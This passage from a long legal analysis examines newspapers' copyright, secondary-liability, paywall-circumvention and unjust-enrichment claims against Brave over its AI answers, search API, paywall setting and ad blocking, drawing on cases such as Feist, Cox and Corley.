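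| Writing | The model composes an answer | The model may reword the passages or repeat them |
| Display | Shows the answer with links to sources | The reader sees any wording the model repeated |

Even a completely reworded answer therefore starts with the newspaper's own sentences. Brave could argue that the copy in the prompt doesn't last long enough to count. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that a cable company did not make "copies" in the legal sense by holding pieces of television programs in a buffer for up to 1.2 seconds. A prompt may last longer than that. Brave says Ask Brave chats expire by default after 24 hours of inactivity, and if it keeps the source passages with the chat, a court could well treat them as copies.

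### Short, linked and common

Brave has long stressed that its answers credit their sources, and when it launched the Summarizer, it promised to cite the original sources "at all times via links". In its answer to Brave's second complaint, News Corp (2026) admitted that certain Brave summaries linked to the sites they drew on, but accused Brave of designing the Summarizer to divert traffic from publishers. News Corp's counterclaims covered only the summaries Brave sold to businesses, not those it showed its own users.

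Copyright law has no general exception for people who name the source they copy. The link matters more for market harm, because a reader who clicks it visits the newspaper's site. That argument suited the Summarizer better than it suits Ask Brave. Someone who reads two sentences about a city budget may want the rest of the story, but Ask Brave gives long answers and takes follow-up questions, so its users have less reason to leave. Brave could help its case by showing how often they click on the links.

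Brave can also point out that Google and Microsoft put AI-written answers in their search engines. This makes Ask Brave look like a normal search feature, but it doesn't make it lawful, and the same four newspapers are already suing Microsoft. The publishers in that case argue that using articles to ground a chatbot's answers serves the same purpose as the articles themselves, delivering news to readers, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They would presumably say the same about Ask Brave.

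### Facts are free, wording is not

Brave's best argument for its answers is that nobody owns the facts in a news story. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that copyright does not protect facts, however much work went into gathering them. Copyright protects the author's original wording and, to some extent, an original selection and arrangement of facts. So if a newspaper spends months uncovering a scandal, a competitor can report it in its own words an hour later.

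Suppose a newspaper published this invented item:

> Harlow Street library closed for good on Tuesday, when the city council voted 6 to 3 to shut it and save $400,000 a year. Outside, retired bus driver Ada Moreno, who learned to read there, stood in the rain holding her library card.

An AI model could answer a question about the library in several ways:

| Type of answer | Example | Likely treatment |
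|---|---|---|
| Restatement of facts | The city is closing Harlow Street library. Council members approved the plan 6–3 on Tuesday and expect it to save $400,000 annually. | Lawful |
| Close paraphrase | Harlow Street library's lights went dark for the last time Tuesday after a tired council voted 6–3 to shut it, saving $400,000 a year. Outside in the rain, Ada Moreno, a former bus driver who learned to read there, clutched her library card. | Probably infringing unless fair use applies |
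| Verbatim copy | The lights at Harlow Street library went out for good on Tuesday, when a weary city council voted 6 to 3 to close it and save $400,000 a year. | Infringing unless fair use applies |

The paraphrase changes many of the words but keeps the image of the lights, the description of the council and the order in which the reporter told the story. The restatement might reduce visits to the newspaper's site by just as much, but it copies nothing that copyright protects.

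In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline Business Data* (1999), the Second Circuit considered English abstracts of Japanese business articles that Comline sold. The court held that most of the disputed abstracts infringed because they followed the articles' structure and wording too closely, and it rejected Comline's fair use defense. That decision binds the New York judge, and Brave can't avoid it just by having a model change some words.

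Short answers can also infringe copyright. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine quoted about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir. The Supreme Court ruled against the magazine, partly because it had taken the most important passages. Brave's position is somewhat better because newspaper articles are already public when it copies them.

The same distinction between facts and prose applies to publishers' lawsuits against AI companies over training. Experts told Law360 that the publishers must prove either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism (*News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*).

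Even if Ask Brave's answers contain only facts, Brave still has to justify giving the model a copy of the article. It could cite *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit ruled that it was fair use for a game developer to copy Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games, because the developer had no other way to get at the unprotected elements. Brave could argue that its model likewise needs to read an article to extract the facts. This is a good defense of answers that restate the facts, but it doesn't help when the model repeats the article's wording.

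### The Chicago Tribune answer

The publishers allege that one Ask Brave answer reproduced more than 1,200 words of a Chicago Tribune article, about as much text as 24 of the 300-character snippets Brave described to the California court. If the allegation is accurate, Brave can't defend that answer as short or as a restatement of facts.

The answer also suggests that Brave put at least 1,200 words of the article in its model's prompt. A language model can repeat text it memorized in training, but it's unlikely to repeat that much, and it can't have memorized a story newer than its training data.

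Reporters have repeated the word count but have said little about the prompt or how many other questions the newspapers tried, and a judge will want to know both. If someone asked what the Chicago city council had decided that week and got back most of an article, ordinary readers are probably getting similar answers. If a lawyer's investigator requested a particular article in full and got it on the fiftieth attempt, the result would be weak evidence about ordinary use, though it would still show that Ask Brave can reproduce an article when asked.

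Brave will probably demand the newspapers' prompts and failed attempts. In March 2026, OpenAI similarly asked for the prompts behind a Times exhibit of copied ChatGPT outputs and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

The law professor Matthew Sag has urged the court in the OpenAI litigation to judge AI systems by their outputs "under realistic conditions" (Sag 2026, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). That standard would help Brave if its AI reproduces long passages only in response to unusual prompts.

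### If long copies are rare, or common

Brave would not escape liability for the Tribune answer by proving that the answer was unusual. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures* (1936), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit wrote that plagiarists can't excuse themselves by showing how much of their work they did not copy. Infringement also doesn't require intent, so Brave could owe damages for a copy its model made by accident.

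But if Brave's AI rarely copied articles, Brave could more easily protect the rest of the service. It could defend ordinary answers as restatements of fact, limit damages to the articles the newspapers prove it copied, and offer to prevent further copying. A judge might then order Brave to prevent that copying instead of barring it from answering questions about the news.

Even rare copying could produce thousands of copies a year. OpenAI's expert found verbatim outputs from ChatGPT 24 times in 20 million conversations. If Brave's AI produced long copies at the same rate, the 15 million answers a day that Brave reported in September 2025 would include about 18 such copies a day, or some 6,600 a year. If each copied a different registered work, the minimum statutory damages for a year's copies would be about $4.9 million.

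ChatGPT may not be a good guide to Ask Brave, though. The longest match in those tests was 43 words, compared with more than 1,200 in the alleged Tribune copy. ChatGPT also answers many questions without looking anything up, while Ask Brave is built to give its model text from web pages.

If Ask Brave often copied long passages from articles, Brave could no longer describe it as a tool that extracts facts, and its links would help the defense less because many readers would already have the article. The Second Circuit's decision against TVEyes, a service that supplied television clips, would become a serious obstacle. The newspapers could also argue that Brave must have known what its product was doing, which would support higher damages for willful infringement.

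Finding out may be difficult because Brave says that chats expire and that it doesn't retain users' IP addresses, so it may have few old answers for an expert to count. OpenAI had far more, and in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to hand over 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing books and news articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

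Brave now has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and the newspapers may ask the judge to make it keep some chats, which would conflict with its privacy promises. Alternatively, experts for both sides could give Ask Brave a large set of ordinary questions and compare its answers with the source articles. But that would measure only how the product works on the day of the test, and Brave may have changed it since the newspapers ran their own tests.

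Brave could add a filter of its own fairly easily. When Ask Brave writes an answer, Brave has both the draft and the source passages, so its software could compare them and reject a draft that repeats too much of the passages. The newspapers could ask why Brave hadn't done this already, or why its filter had failed.

### What courts have decided about AI answers

The ruling closest to Ask Brave is *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*, from November 2025. About 14 news and magazine publishers had sued Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, partly over what they called "substitutive summaries". Cohere argued that many of the summaries used only the facts and put them into "new and original sentences". Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim.

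*Reflections on Judge McMahon's denial of partial motion to dismiss* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) describes the publishers' 75 examples, on which McMahon based her decision. Fifty were verbatim copies, and 25 mixed verbatim copying with close paraphrase, so McMahon did not need to decide whether a summary that takes only facts can infringe. The Chicago Tribune answer resembles the copies in Cohere's case, so Brave is unlikely to get a claim over it dismissed by arguing that copyright doesn't protect facts.

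Cohere also said that the publishers' investigators had to break its terms of service to get those outputs. McMahon did not find this relevant so early in the case. According to the same blog, this should matter much more at summary judgment or trial, when the publishers may have to show what happens in normal use.

Brave can rely on Judge Sidney Stein's April 2025 ruling, which dismissed the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim that ChatGPT's "abridgments" of its articles infringed copyright. He dismissed the claim with prejudice, so the Center could not bring it again. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that Stein also dismissed state-law misappropriation claims. Publishers may therefore find it hard to use state law to protect facts that copyright does not cover.

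Stein later let authors pursue claims over ChatGPT's plot summaries, but the rulings are easy to reconcile. A novelist invents the plot, so a detailed summary can take protected expression even if it uses different words. Copyright does not protect the facts in a news story, such as a council vote, because the reporter did not invent them.

The suits against Perplexity, whose "answer engine" resembles Ask Brave, have been less informative so far. The Times and the Chicago Tribune are suing it over the articles it copied and the answers it gave, according to Law360's *NYT, Chicago Tribune Sue Perplexity Over 'Verbatim' Outputs* (2025). CNN has sued too, and Perplexity has replied that it can't be liable for automated responses to users' prompts. None of these suits appears to have produced a ruling on whether Perplexity's answers infringe.

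In 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over content from Westlaw, a legal database. The court explicitly said that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Its rulings also do not bind New York judges.

Stein will probably make the next important decision. OpenAI, Microsoft and the news publishers all asked him for summary judgment on September 4, 2026. On November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals. He had not ruled as of November 11, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

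Most of the argument there concerns training. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI says the publishers' own motion covers only training and that they confuse training with ChatGPT's separate web-browsing feature. But the publishers also argued against retrieval-augmented generation when they opposed the AI companies' motions, so Stein may rule on that too.

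A decision that training is fair use would not necessarily help Ask Brave. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in a brief it asked to file on October 29 that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not (Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*).

Stein's ruling poses less legal risk to Brave than to the newspapers. If he rules against OpenAI, the decision may persuade Brave's judge but can't bind Brave, which is not a party. All four newspapers are parties, and under *Blonder-Tongue Laboratories v. University of Illinois Foundation* (1971), a party that has fully litigated an issue and lost can be held to that result when it sues someone else. If the newspapers lost on retrieval-augmented generation, Brave could try to use the finding against them. It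 would have to show that the issue was the same, and an answer containing 1,200 words of a Tribune article would make that difficult.

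## Responsibility for customers, users and paywalls

The newspapers also want to hold Brave responsible for how their articles are used by AI companies that buy its search results and by people who use its browser. In a separate count, they accuse Brave of circumvention, because the browser has a setting that gets readers past paywalls.

No report shows Brave responding to these claims in New York. Its California filings give little indication of how it would respond, because News Corp accused Brave only of direct infringement there and Brave did not ask for a ruling on circumvention. Brave could raise the defenses below, but it has not done so publicly.

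### Someone else must have infringed

Contributory infringement means intentionally encouraging or equipping someone else to infringe. Vicarious infringement means profiting directly from someone else's infringement while having the right and ability to stop it. For either claim, the newspapers must first prove that an AI company or a reader infringed.

Rijo reports that the newspapers call the AI companies "the knowing receivers of that stolen content" in both complaints, but Brave is the only defendant. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Temple v. Synthes* (1990) that a plaintiff can sue one wrongdoer without suing others who share the blame. Suing only Brave does make evidence harder to get, because the newspapers will probably need subpoenas to learn what Anthropic or Mistral did with the text, and those companies have strong reasons to resist.

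Brave's AI customers might infringe by storing articles, training models on them, or repeating long passages to users. Brave could cite the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings on AI training to argue that its customers' use was fair. But the judge in *Bartz* did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a permanent library of pirated books, and the newspapers may argue that text from Brave is no better than those books. Their lawyer, Steven Lieberman, has said that "buying stolen goods secondhand doesn't make them legitimate", according to Bot Mutiny.

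Infringement by readers is harder to prove, because reading an article doesn't infringe copyright, even if the reader should have paid. The newspapers would have to rely on the temporary copy that a browser makes when it loads a page. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the 2007 case about image search, the Ninth Circuit said such automatic copies were fair use in the circumstances. The newspapers could reply that they permit only subscribers to load the full article. They would have a better claim against readers who saved articles and shared them, but the press reports don't describe any such readers.

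| What the newspapers must prove | AI companies | Browser users |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement by someone else | Possible, depending on what each company did | Doubtful if they only read the article |
| Contributory: Brave encouraged infringement, or its service has no substantial lawful use | Brave promoted the API for AI training | Brave promoted the paywall setting |
| Vicarious: Brave could supervise the infringer | It can cut off a customer, but may not see what the customer does | It can remove the setting |
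| Vicarious: Brave profited directly | It charges for each search | It charges nothing for reading an article |

### What the Supreme Court decided in Cox

For decades, the Second Circuit used a broad test for contributory infringement. Under *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists* (1971), anyone who knew about infringement and materially contributed to it could be liable. The US Supreme Court greatly narrowed the test in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026).

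Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Record companies hired MarkMonitor to trace illegal music sharing, and it sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years. Each notice identified a connection that someone had apparently used to infringe. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, and said this ended 98% of the infringement identified. But it permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

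On March 25, 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this in one of two ways:

- The provider induced infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts. The Court's example was *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which file-sharing companies had marketed their software as a tool for infringing.
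- The provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder did not meet this description in 1984, because people could lawfully use it to record a program and watch it later.

A company is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe or fails to stop them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the new rule too narrow. She pointed out that an internet provider could now safely sell a connection to a customer who admits that another company cut him off for piracy.

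In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, law professor Tyler Ochoa says the *Cox* majority "seemingly" rejected the old test of knowledge plus material contribution. Parties to lawsuits in New York soon changed their positions. Google dropped its defense under the "safe harbor" for online services in a suit by textbook publishers over ads for counterfeit books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Cox' Pivot Moots Publishers' Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). In June, after OpenAI cited *Cox* to challenge a contributory infringement claim, The New York Times (2026) asked permission to rewrite its complaint against the company. World IP Review's *New York Times reframes OpenAI suit, sharpens focus on Microsoft* describes a revised complaint that reflects the tougher test and leaves direct infringement at the center of the case.

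The newspapers therefore knew about *Cox* when they sued Brave. In Rijo's summary, they claim that Brave "induced and supplied" infringement, which roughly matches the two routes to liability that the Supreme Court left open. They can also cite the November 2025 ruling that let publishers pursue secondary claims against Cohere, but it came four months before *Cox*.

### How far Cox helps Brave

Brave should be able to show that it did not tailor the API to infringement. Customers can use it to find weather forecasts, software manuals, government reports and many other pages whose owners want people to find them. The API would still have substantial lawful uses even if every newspaper article it returned led to infringement.

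Inducement is a closer question because Brave advertised what AI companies could do with the results. Stanciuc quotes Brave's marketing as saying the API's most common uses are "in training and grounding several of the Web's biggest large language models". Bot Mutiny reports that the three smaller papers also quote a November 2023 Brave blog post, which said Anthropic "used Brave's Search API to train their latest model, Claude 2". If training on newspaper articles without a license is infringement, these statements look like encouragement of it.

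Brave can answer that it promoted AI training in general, which can be lawful with licensed or public-domain text. Its help-page warning about storing results without the rights to them also helps its defense. But Cox did more by sending warnings to individual subscribers and suspending some of them, and no report describes Brave doing the same to an AI company.

The newspapers' best precedent on inducement may be *Kalem Co. v. Harper Brothers* (1911), which the Supreme Court cited with approval in *Cox*. Kalem had made an unauthorized film of the novel *Ben-Hur* and sold copies to exhibitors. The Court held the company liable for the showings because it had advertised the film for that use. Kalem, like Brave, supplied the material itself, whereas Cox supplied an internet connection and Sony a video recorder, and neither company chose what people would copy.

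That difference matters even more for direct infringement, which *Cox* did not change. The newspapers accuse Brave of selecting passages from its own stored copies and sending them to paying customers. News Corp likewise alleged in California that "Brave alone decided" how much of an article to put in each snippet. If these allegations describe Brave's API correctly, Brave can't defeat the direct claim by comparing itself to an internet provider.

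Brave could try to connect the two claims by arguing first that customers cause the copying by sending queries, so any direct infringement is theirs, and then that *Cox* protects it from responsibility for those customers. Perplexity (2026) argued similarly in its April motion against the Times and the Chicago Tribune, attacking the direct claim over its answers and then the contributory and vicarious claims. It also argued that, under one count, the papers had alleged no facts about "virtually all" of their registered works. Brave could say the same, since the reported tests cover a handful of articles and the complaints list millions.

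The first step is the weak one. In *Cartoon Network*, the Second Circuit also held that the cable company's customers, not the company, made the copies on its remote video recorder. But each of those customers chose a particular program and pressed a button to record it. When someone asks Brave's API about a city budget, Brave's software chooses the article and which paragraphs to return. Brave also copied the page into its index without any customer asking it to.

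*Cox* is likely to help Brave most against the contributory claim, and may well defeat it, but that claim matters least. Brave would still face the direct claim over the same text. If the newspapers win the direct claim, the contributory claim would add little to the statutory damages, because they are limited to one award per work.

The Times's requests for Brave to stop are also less useful for the contributory claim after *Cox*, in which the record companies' 163,148 notices did not prove that Cox intended its subscribers to infringe. The Times could still use its requests to show that Brave's own copying was willful.

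### What is left of the vicarious claim

In *Cox*, the federal appeals court in Richmond threw out the vicarious infringement verdict because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case, so the older test still applies. That test doesn't require proof that Brave intended the infringement or even knew about it.

The newspapers have a better argument about profit than the record companies had against Cox. An internet subscriber pays for the connection whether or not anyone uses it to pirate music. Brave charges for searches, so it earns money each time it sends an AI company an article. In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963), the Second Circuit held a department store owner liable for bootleg records sold by a business operating inside its stores, partly because the owner took a percentage of the sales.

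Brave can point out that it charges the same half a cent whether a search returns a Times article or a recipe. Customers also pay before they do anything with the text. If a customer infringes by training a model on it months later, Brave earns nothing extra. The newspapers could respond that customers pay for Brave's index because it contains fresh news, so access to the newspapers' articles helps attract customers.

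Control is the larger problem for the newspapers. The owner in *Shapiro* could supervise the record sellers in its stores. Brave can stop supplying an AI company, and its API terms limit what customers may store, but it may be unable to check whether they comply. In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon*, the Ninth Circuit found that Google could end its advertising deals with infringing websites but had no practical ability to stop the infringement on those sites. A New York judge need not follow that decision, but Brave's relationship with its customers is similar.

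The vicarious claim over readers is instead weak on financial benefit. Brave could probably remove the paywall setting in a browser update, which is a form of control. But the browser is free, so the newspapers would have to show that the setting attracts users from whom Brave earns money in other ways. They would also have to prove that those readers infringed. The circumvention count probably matters because it may not require any infringement.

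### How the paywall setting works

Brave's browser blocks ads and trackers using filter lists, which are files of rules about which parts of a page to load or display. According to *adblock-lists*, Brave's public collection of these files, the browser relies heavily on lists that volunteers maintain. It uses three of them by default, EasyList, EasyPrivacy and uBlock Origin, and Brave offers other lists as options.

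Getting past paywalls is also optional. Rijo describes it as a setting that users switch on, which suggests it is off by default. On Brave's user forum, Biskana asked about an option called "Bypass Paywalls Clean Filters". Another user, Saoiray, replied that it was meant to help people get past paywalls but no longer worked well, apparently because companies had taken legal action against its maintainers. Saoiray wondered whether the option should stay on Brave's list.

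Neither user was speaking for Brave, and the option they discussed may differ from the "Paywall blocker" in the complaints. But if Brave's current setting also depends on an outside list, the company could say that it didn't write the rules or choose the newspapers they affect.

### Breaking a lock and supplying the tool

The ban on breaking a lock, § 1201(a)(1)(A), covers only a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The ban on supplying tools, § 1201(a)(2), applies to a tool that meets any one of three conditions:

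1. Its maker designed it primarily for circumvention.
2. It has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention.
3. Its supplier markets it for circumvention.

Brave has a reasonable answer to the first provision. A reader turns the setting on and opens the article, so Brave can say that the reader is the one who circumvents the paywall. The newspapers could say that Brave's software circumvents it, but the software runs on the reader's device and because the reader chose to use it.

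That answer does little against the second provision, which applies to suppliers because other people use their tools. It also probably does not matter that volunteers wrote the list. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, although the site's operators had not written it. The order also barred them from knowingly linking to other sites that offered the program. Including a list in a browser's settings menu seems at least as direct as such a link.

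### Whether a paywall "effectively controls access"

Brave's best argument on this count is that some paywalls only cover an article that the publisher has already sent in full. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI browsers sneak past blockers and paywalls* names *MIT Technology Review*, *National Geographic* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* among the publishers that do this. The *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg instead keep the full text on their servers until they have checked the reader's account.

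A paywall that withholds an article's text is much closer to a lock than one that covers text already sent to the browser. If Brave's setting only changes how the browser handles a page, it can't reveal text that the server never sent, so the dispute probably concerns covered articles and perhaps the counters that allow a few free articles a month. The newspapers would need to show what kind of paywall each of their sites used and that the setting bypassed it.

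Under § 1201, a measure effectively controls access if, in its ordinary operation, a person needs the copyright owner's authority to reach the work, for example by entering a password. The newspapers can argue that their paywalls meet this definition, because an ordinary visitor to a covered article sees a paywall and the authorized way past it is to subscribe. The statute also defines circumvention broadly, to include acts that "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a measure. This wording is awkward for Brave because it promoted its setting with the words "Bypass Paywalls".

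Brave could cite *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a dispute over printer cartridges. Lexmark used a technical check to stop its printers from running a program with rival cartridges, but anyone who bought a printer could read the program's code directly. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the check did not control access to the code, and compared it to a lock on one door of a house when another door has none. Brave would argue that a paywall likewise does not control access to an article if the newspaper sends the full text to everyone.

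A 2022 decision from Connecticut, within the Second Circuit, favors the newspapers. In *Yout v. Recording Industry Association of America*, Yout, which helped people save recordings from YouTube, argued that YouTube already sent every browser what it needed to play them. The trial judge found that YouTube had an effective technical measure because ordinary viewers couldn't get a file to download without a workaround. Yout appealed. The same reasoning would apply to a reader who needs special software to see an article, although the decision does not bind Brave's judge and YouTube's system did more than cover something up.

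In December 2025, in the newest ruling from the court hearing Brave's case, Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented a technical measure by ignoring robots.txt. According to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, on Barry Sookman's blog, it was the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't stop anyone from walking on the grass.

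This helps Brave somewhat, since it shows that a publisher's stated wishes are not enough. But a paywall that hides the text is more than a sign, because most readers can't read the article until they get past it. Stein's reasoning would be more useful to Brave if the newspapers tried to extend the circumvention count to its crawler. Bloomberg Government reports that Reddit has made a similar claim, suing Perplexity over data-scraping under the same 1998 law.

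Brave could also warn that the newspapers' interpretation would make a lot of ordinary software illegal. Columbia Journalism Review found that two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, could read articles that paywalls hid from human visitors. About ten years ago, a newspaper trade association asked the Federal Trade Commission to ban tools for "evading metered subscription systems and paywalls". The digital rights group EFF said the association's requests threatened privacy software such as Tor, which conceals a user's identity online. Readers who delete tracking files to protect their privacy may also unintentionally reset a newspaper's count of the free articles they have read.

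That is a good reason not to treat every privacy feature as a paywall-breaking tool, but it is a weaker defense of a setting whose stated purpose is to get past paywalls.

### What the setting is for

Brave will probably want the court to consider the browser as a whole. Most people presumably use it for ordinary browsing, and under *Cox* and the Betamax decision, such widespread lawful use would be a strong defense to a contributory claim.

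Section 1201(a)(2) works differently because it covers a product "or part thereof". In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), a California trial judge ruled against a company because one part of its DVD-copying software existed only to get around the disks' encryption, even though the software had lawful uses. A New York judge who took the same approach would consider the purpose of the paywall setting itself, and it's hard to think of one other than getting around paywalls.

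Brave's advertising alone could satisfy § 1201(a)(2), since the provision's three conditions are alternatives. The newspapers say Brave promoted the setting as working on "hundreds of top publishers", a phrase Slashdot takes from The Verge's coverage. Brave could argue that it was describing how to remove an annoying pop-up from a page the reader already had. But if the paywall controlled access, Brave will have trouble explaining the advertising.

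Fair use probably won't help either. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit said that § 1201 targets circumvention, not what people do with the material afterward. Brave might prefer *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), in which a different federal appeals court required some connection between circumvention and copyright infringement. In that case, people who used a universal remote control to open their own garage doors didn't infringe any copyright. Brave could argue that people who merely read an article don't either.

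In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected *Chamberlain*'s requirement, so moving the New York suits to California would make this argument harder for Brave. The argument is still available in New York, though *Corley* makes it difficult.

Damages would depend on how the court counted violations. If 1% of the browser's 109 million monthly users had switched the setting on, and the court counted one violation per user, the $200 minimum per violation would total about $218 million. Brave may not know how many people used the setting, and the newspapers can recover only for violations that injured them, so the total could be far smaller. Brave could remove the setting without affecting its search engine or API. That would limit future violations, but the newspapers could still seek damages for past ones.

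## Blocking publishers' ads and selling its own

The newspapers' last count, unjust enrichment, is about the money Brave earned from its own ads while its browser blocked theirs. Rijo describes no difference between the Times's version of the count and the smaller papers' version.

Brave publicly defended its ad blocking in 2016, when a group of publishers that included the Times threatened legal action. No report shows Brave repeating that defense since November 2026. It didn't need to in the California case, where ad blocking was not in dispute.

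### What Brave blocks and what it sells

The browser's ad blocker, Shields, is on by default. It blocks "third-party" ads and trackers, which a web page loads from another company's servers. According to Brave's *How do I use Shields while browsing?*, Shields doesn't block first-party ads, which are part of the site itself, unless the user chooses an "Aggressive" setting. Users can also turn Shields off for a particular site.

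A newspaper that served ads from its own site could therefore still reach most Brave users. But many publishers use an outside ad server, often Google's, even for ads they sell themselves, and Brave would probably block those ads.

Brave sells several kinds of ads of its own:

| Ad | Where it appears | On by default? | How Brave chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ad | Brave's search results | Yes | Search query and country |
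| New-tab image | The page that opens with a new tab | Yes | Country |
| Notification | A pop-up while the user browses | No | Interests inferred from browsing |

Jean-Paul Schmetz, Brave's ads chief, described the targeting of search and new-tab ads in AdExchanger's *Why Ad-Blocking Browser Brave Introduced Its Own Ads*. Brave also sells sponsored cards in its news feed. Users can switch off the new-tab images for free but need a paid subscription to remove search ads.

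Users who join the Brave Rewards program get 70% of the revenue from ads in the browser, according to Brave's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Brave pays them in its own cryptocurrency, the Basic Attention Token. Users who haven't joined still see image ads in new tabs, but Brave pays them nothing. Members can pass their tokens on to a website if its owner has registered with Brave, which is the only way a newspaper gets a share of this money.

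### The 2016 plan

In January 2016, Brave announced a browser that was originally meant to replace the ads on publishers' pages with ads that Brave had sold. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Browser Brave Draws Fire from Major News Publishers* (2016) reports that publishers would get 55% of the revenue, while Brave, its advertising partners and users would get 15% each.

Seventeen members of the Newspaper Association of America, now the News Media Alliance, sent Brave a joint letter on April 7, 2016. The signers included the Times and Tribune Publishing, which then owned the Chicago Tribune and the Orlando Sentinel. They called Brave's plan to block publishers' ads and sell its own "blatantly illegal" and compared it to stealing their articles to publish on Brave's website. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Ad Blocking Browser Brave is “Blatantly Illegal,” says NAA* (2016) quotes their threat to seek statutory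 damages of up to $150,000 per work.

The publishers said that their industry spent more than $5 billion a year on reporting in the United States, and that online ads helped them offer it free or cheaply, according to the Newspaper Association of America's *Digital Publishers Put Brave Software on Notice for Substituting Ads* (2016). They also turned down the share of revenue that Brave offered them. Their legal argument was based partly on copyright. MediaPost reports they accused Brave of planning to reproduce their articles, photos and videos without the original ads.

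Brave seems never to have carried out the plan. In an undated note above its reply to the letter, Brave says that it had not launched the program for publishers and had "not yet displayed ads on any pages". But News Corp implied that the scheme once ran when it told the California court in July 2026 that it believed Brave "no longer operates its ad-replacement scheme".

That makes it harder for the newspapers to say Brave is republishing their articles with its own ads. But publishers have also lost the 55% share that Brave once offered them.

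### Brave's reply to the newspapers

Brave's main argument in 2016 was that a browser works for the person using it. A publisher sends a page as a set of instructions and content, and the browser controls how they appear. Brave said browsers were free to "ignore, rearrange, mash-up" what they received. It also denied republishing anything, because a browser changes only what appears on the computer where it runs. If that were republication, Brave said, Safari's Reader mode and screen readers for people with visual impairments would also be republishing.

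Brave gave three other reasons:

- **Privacy:** Third-party ads tracked people without their consent, and news companies profited from this.
- **Security:** Criminals had recently spread malware through ads on the websites of the Times and the BBC.
- **Money:** Brave would pay publishers at least 55% of ad revenue, compared with the average of 45% that it said they were getting.

The argument about browsers is a good defense of blocking ads but a weaker defense of replacing them. People who buy a printed newspaper don't have to look at the ads, and it's hard to see why a website's readers should have to load them. But SHG (2016), in *Monetizing OPC Isn't Brave*, argued that users' rights had "nothing to do with" replacing ads, because Brave was taking over the publisher's way of making money. That criticism is weaker now that Brave sells its ads elsewhere.

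The privacy and security arguments still support Brave's default settings, which mostly block ads from outside companies. They don't justify making money from the same users, though Brave could say that its own ads show how to advertise without tracking people across the web. Brave can no longer argue that it would pay publishers more, because it never started making the payments it had planned.

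### Why the newspapers leave copying out

Both complaints state that the unjust enrichment count does not depend on copying. This is probably meant to avoid preemption by the Copyright Act, which Brave raised as a defense against News Corp's website terms.

In *Briarpatch v. Phoenix Pictures* (2004), a dispute over the film *The Thin Red Line*, the Second Circuit held that the Copyright Act preempted a claim for unjust enrichment. The plaintiffs had to prove that the defendants had gained something, which infringement does not require, but the court did not think this made the claim different enough from infringement. Judge Stein took the same approach in the Ziff Davis case against OpenAI. Sookman (2025) reports that Stein's ruling confirmed earlier decisions that copyright law preempts unjust enrichment claims over AI training.

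The newspapers would probably have lost this count early if they had asked for Brave's profits from copying articles. Blocking an ad is different because Brave's browser doesn't copy the ad, and the newspapers usually don't own its copyright.

Brave could still ask why it is wrong to show an article without its ads. If the newspapers answer that Brave has no right to display or alter their articles, they are making a copyright argument again. Brave could quote the 2016 letter to show that publishers used to see the dispute as a copyright matter.

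The newspapers probably have the better argument on preemption, as long as they limit their claim to lost advertising. But then they need another reason why the money advertisers paid Brave should go to them.

### One reader, one article and two ads

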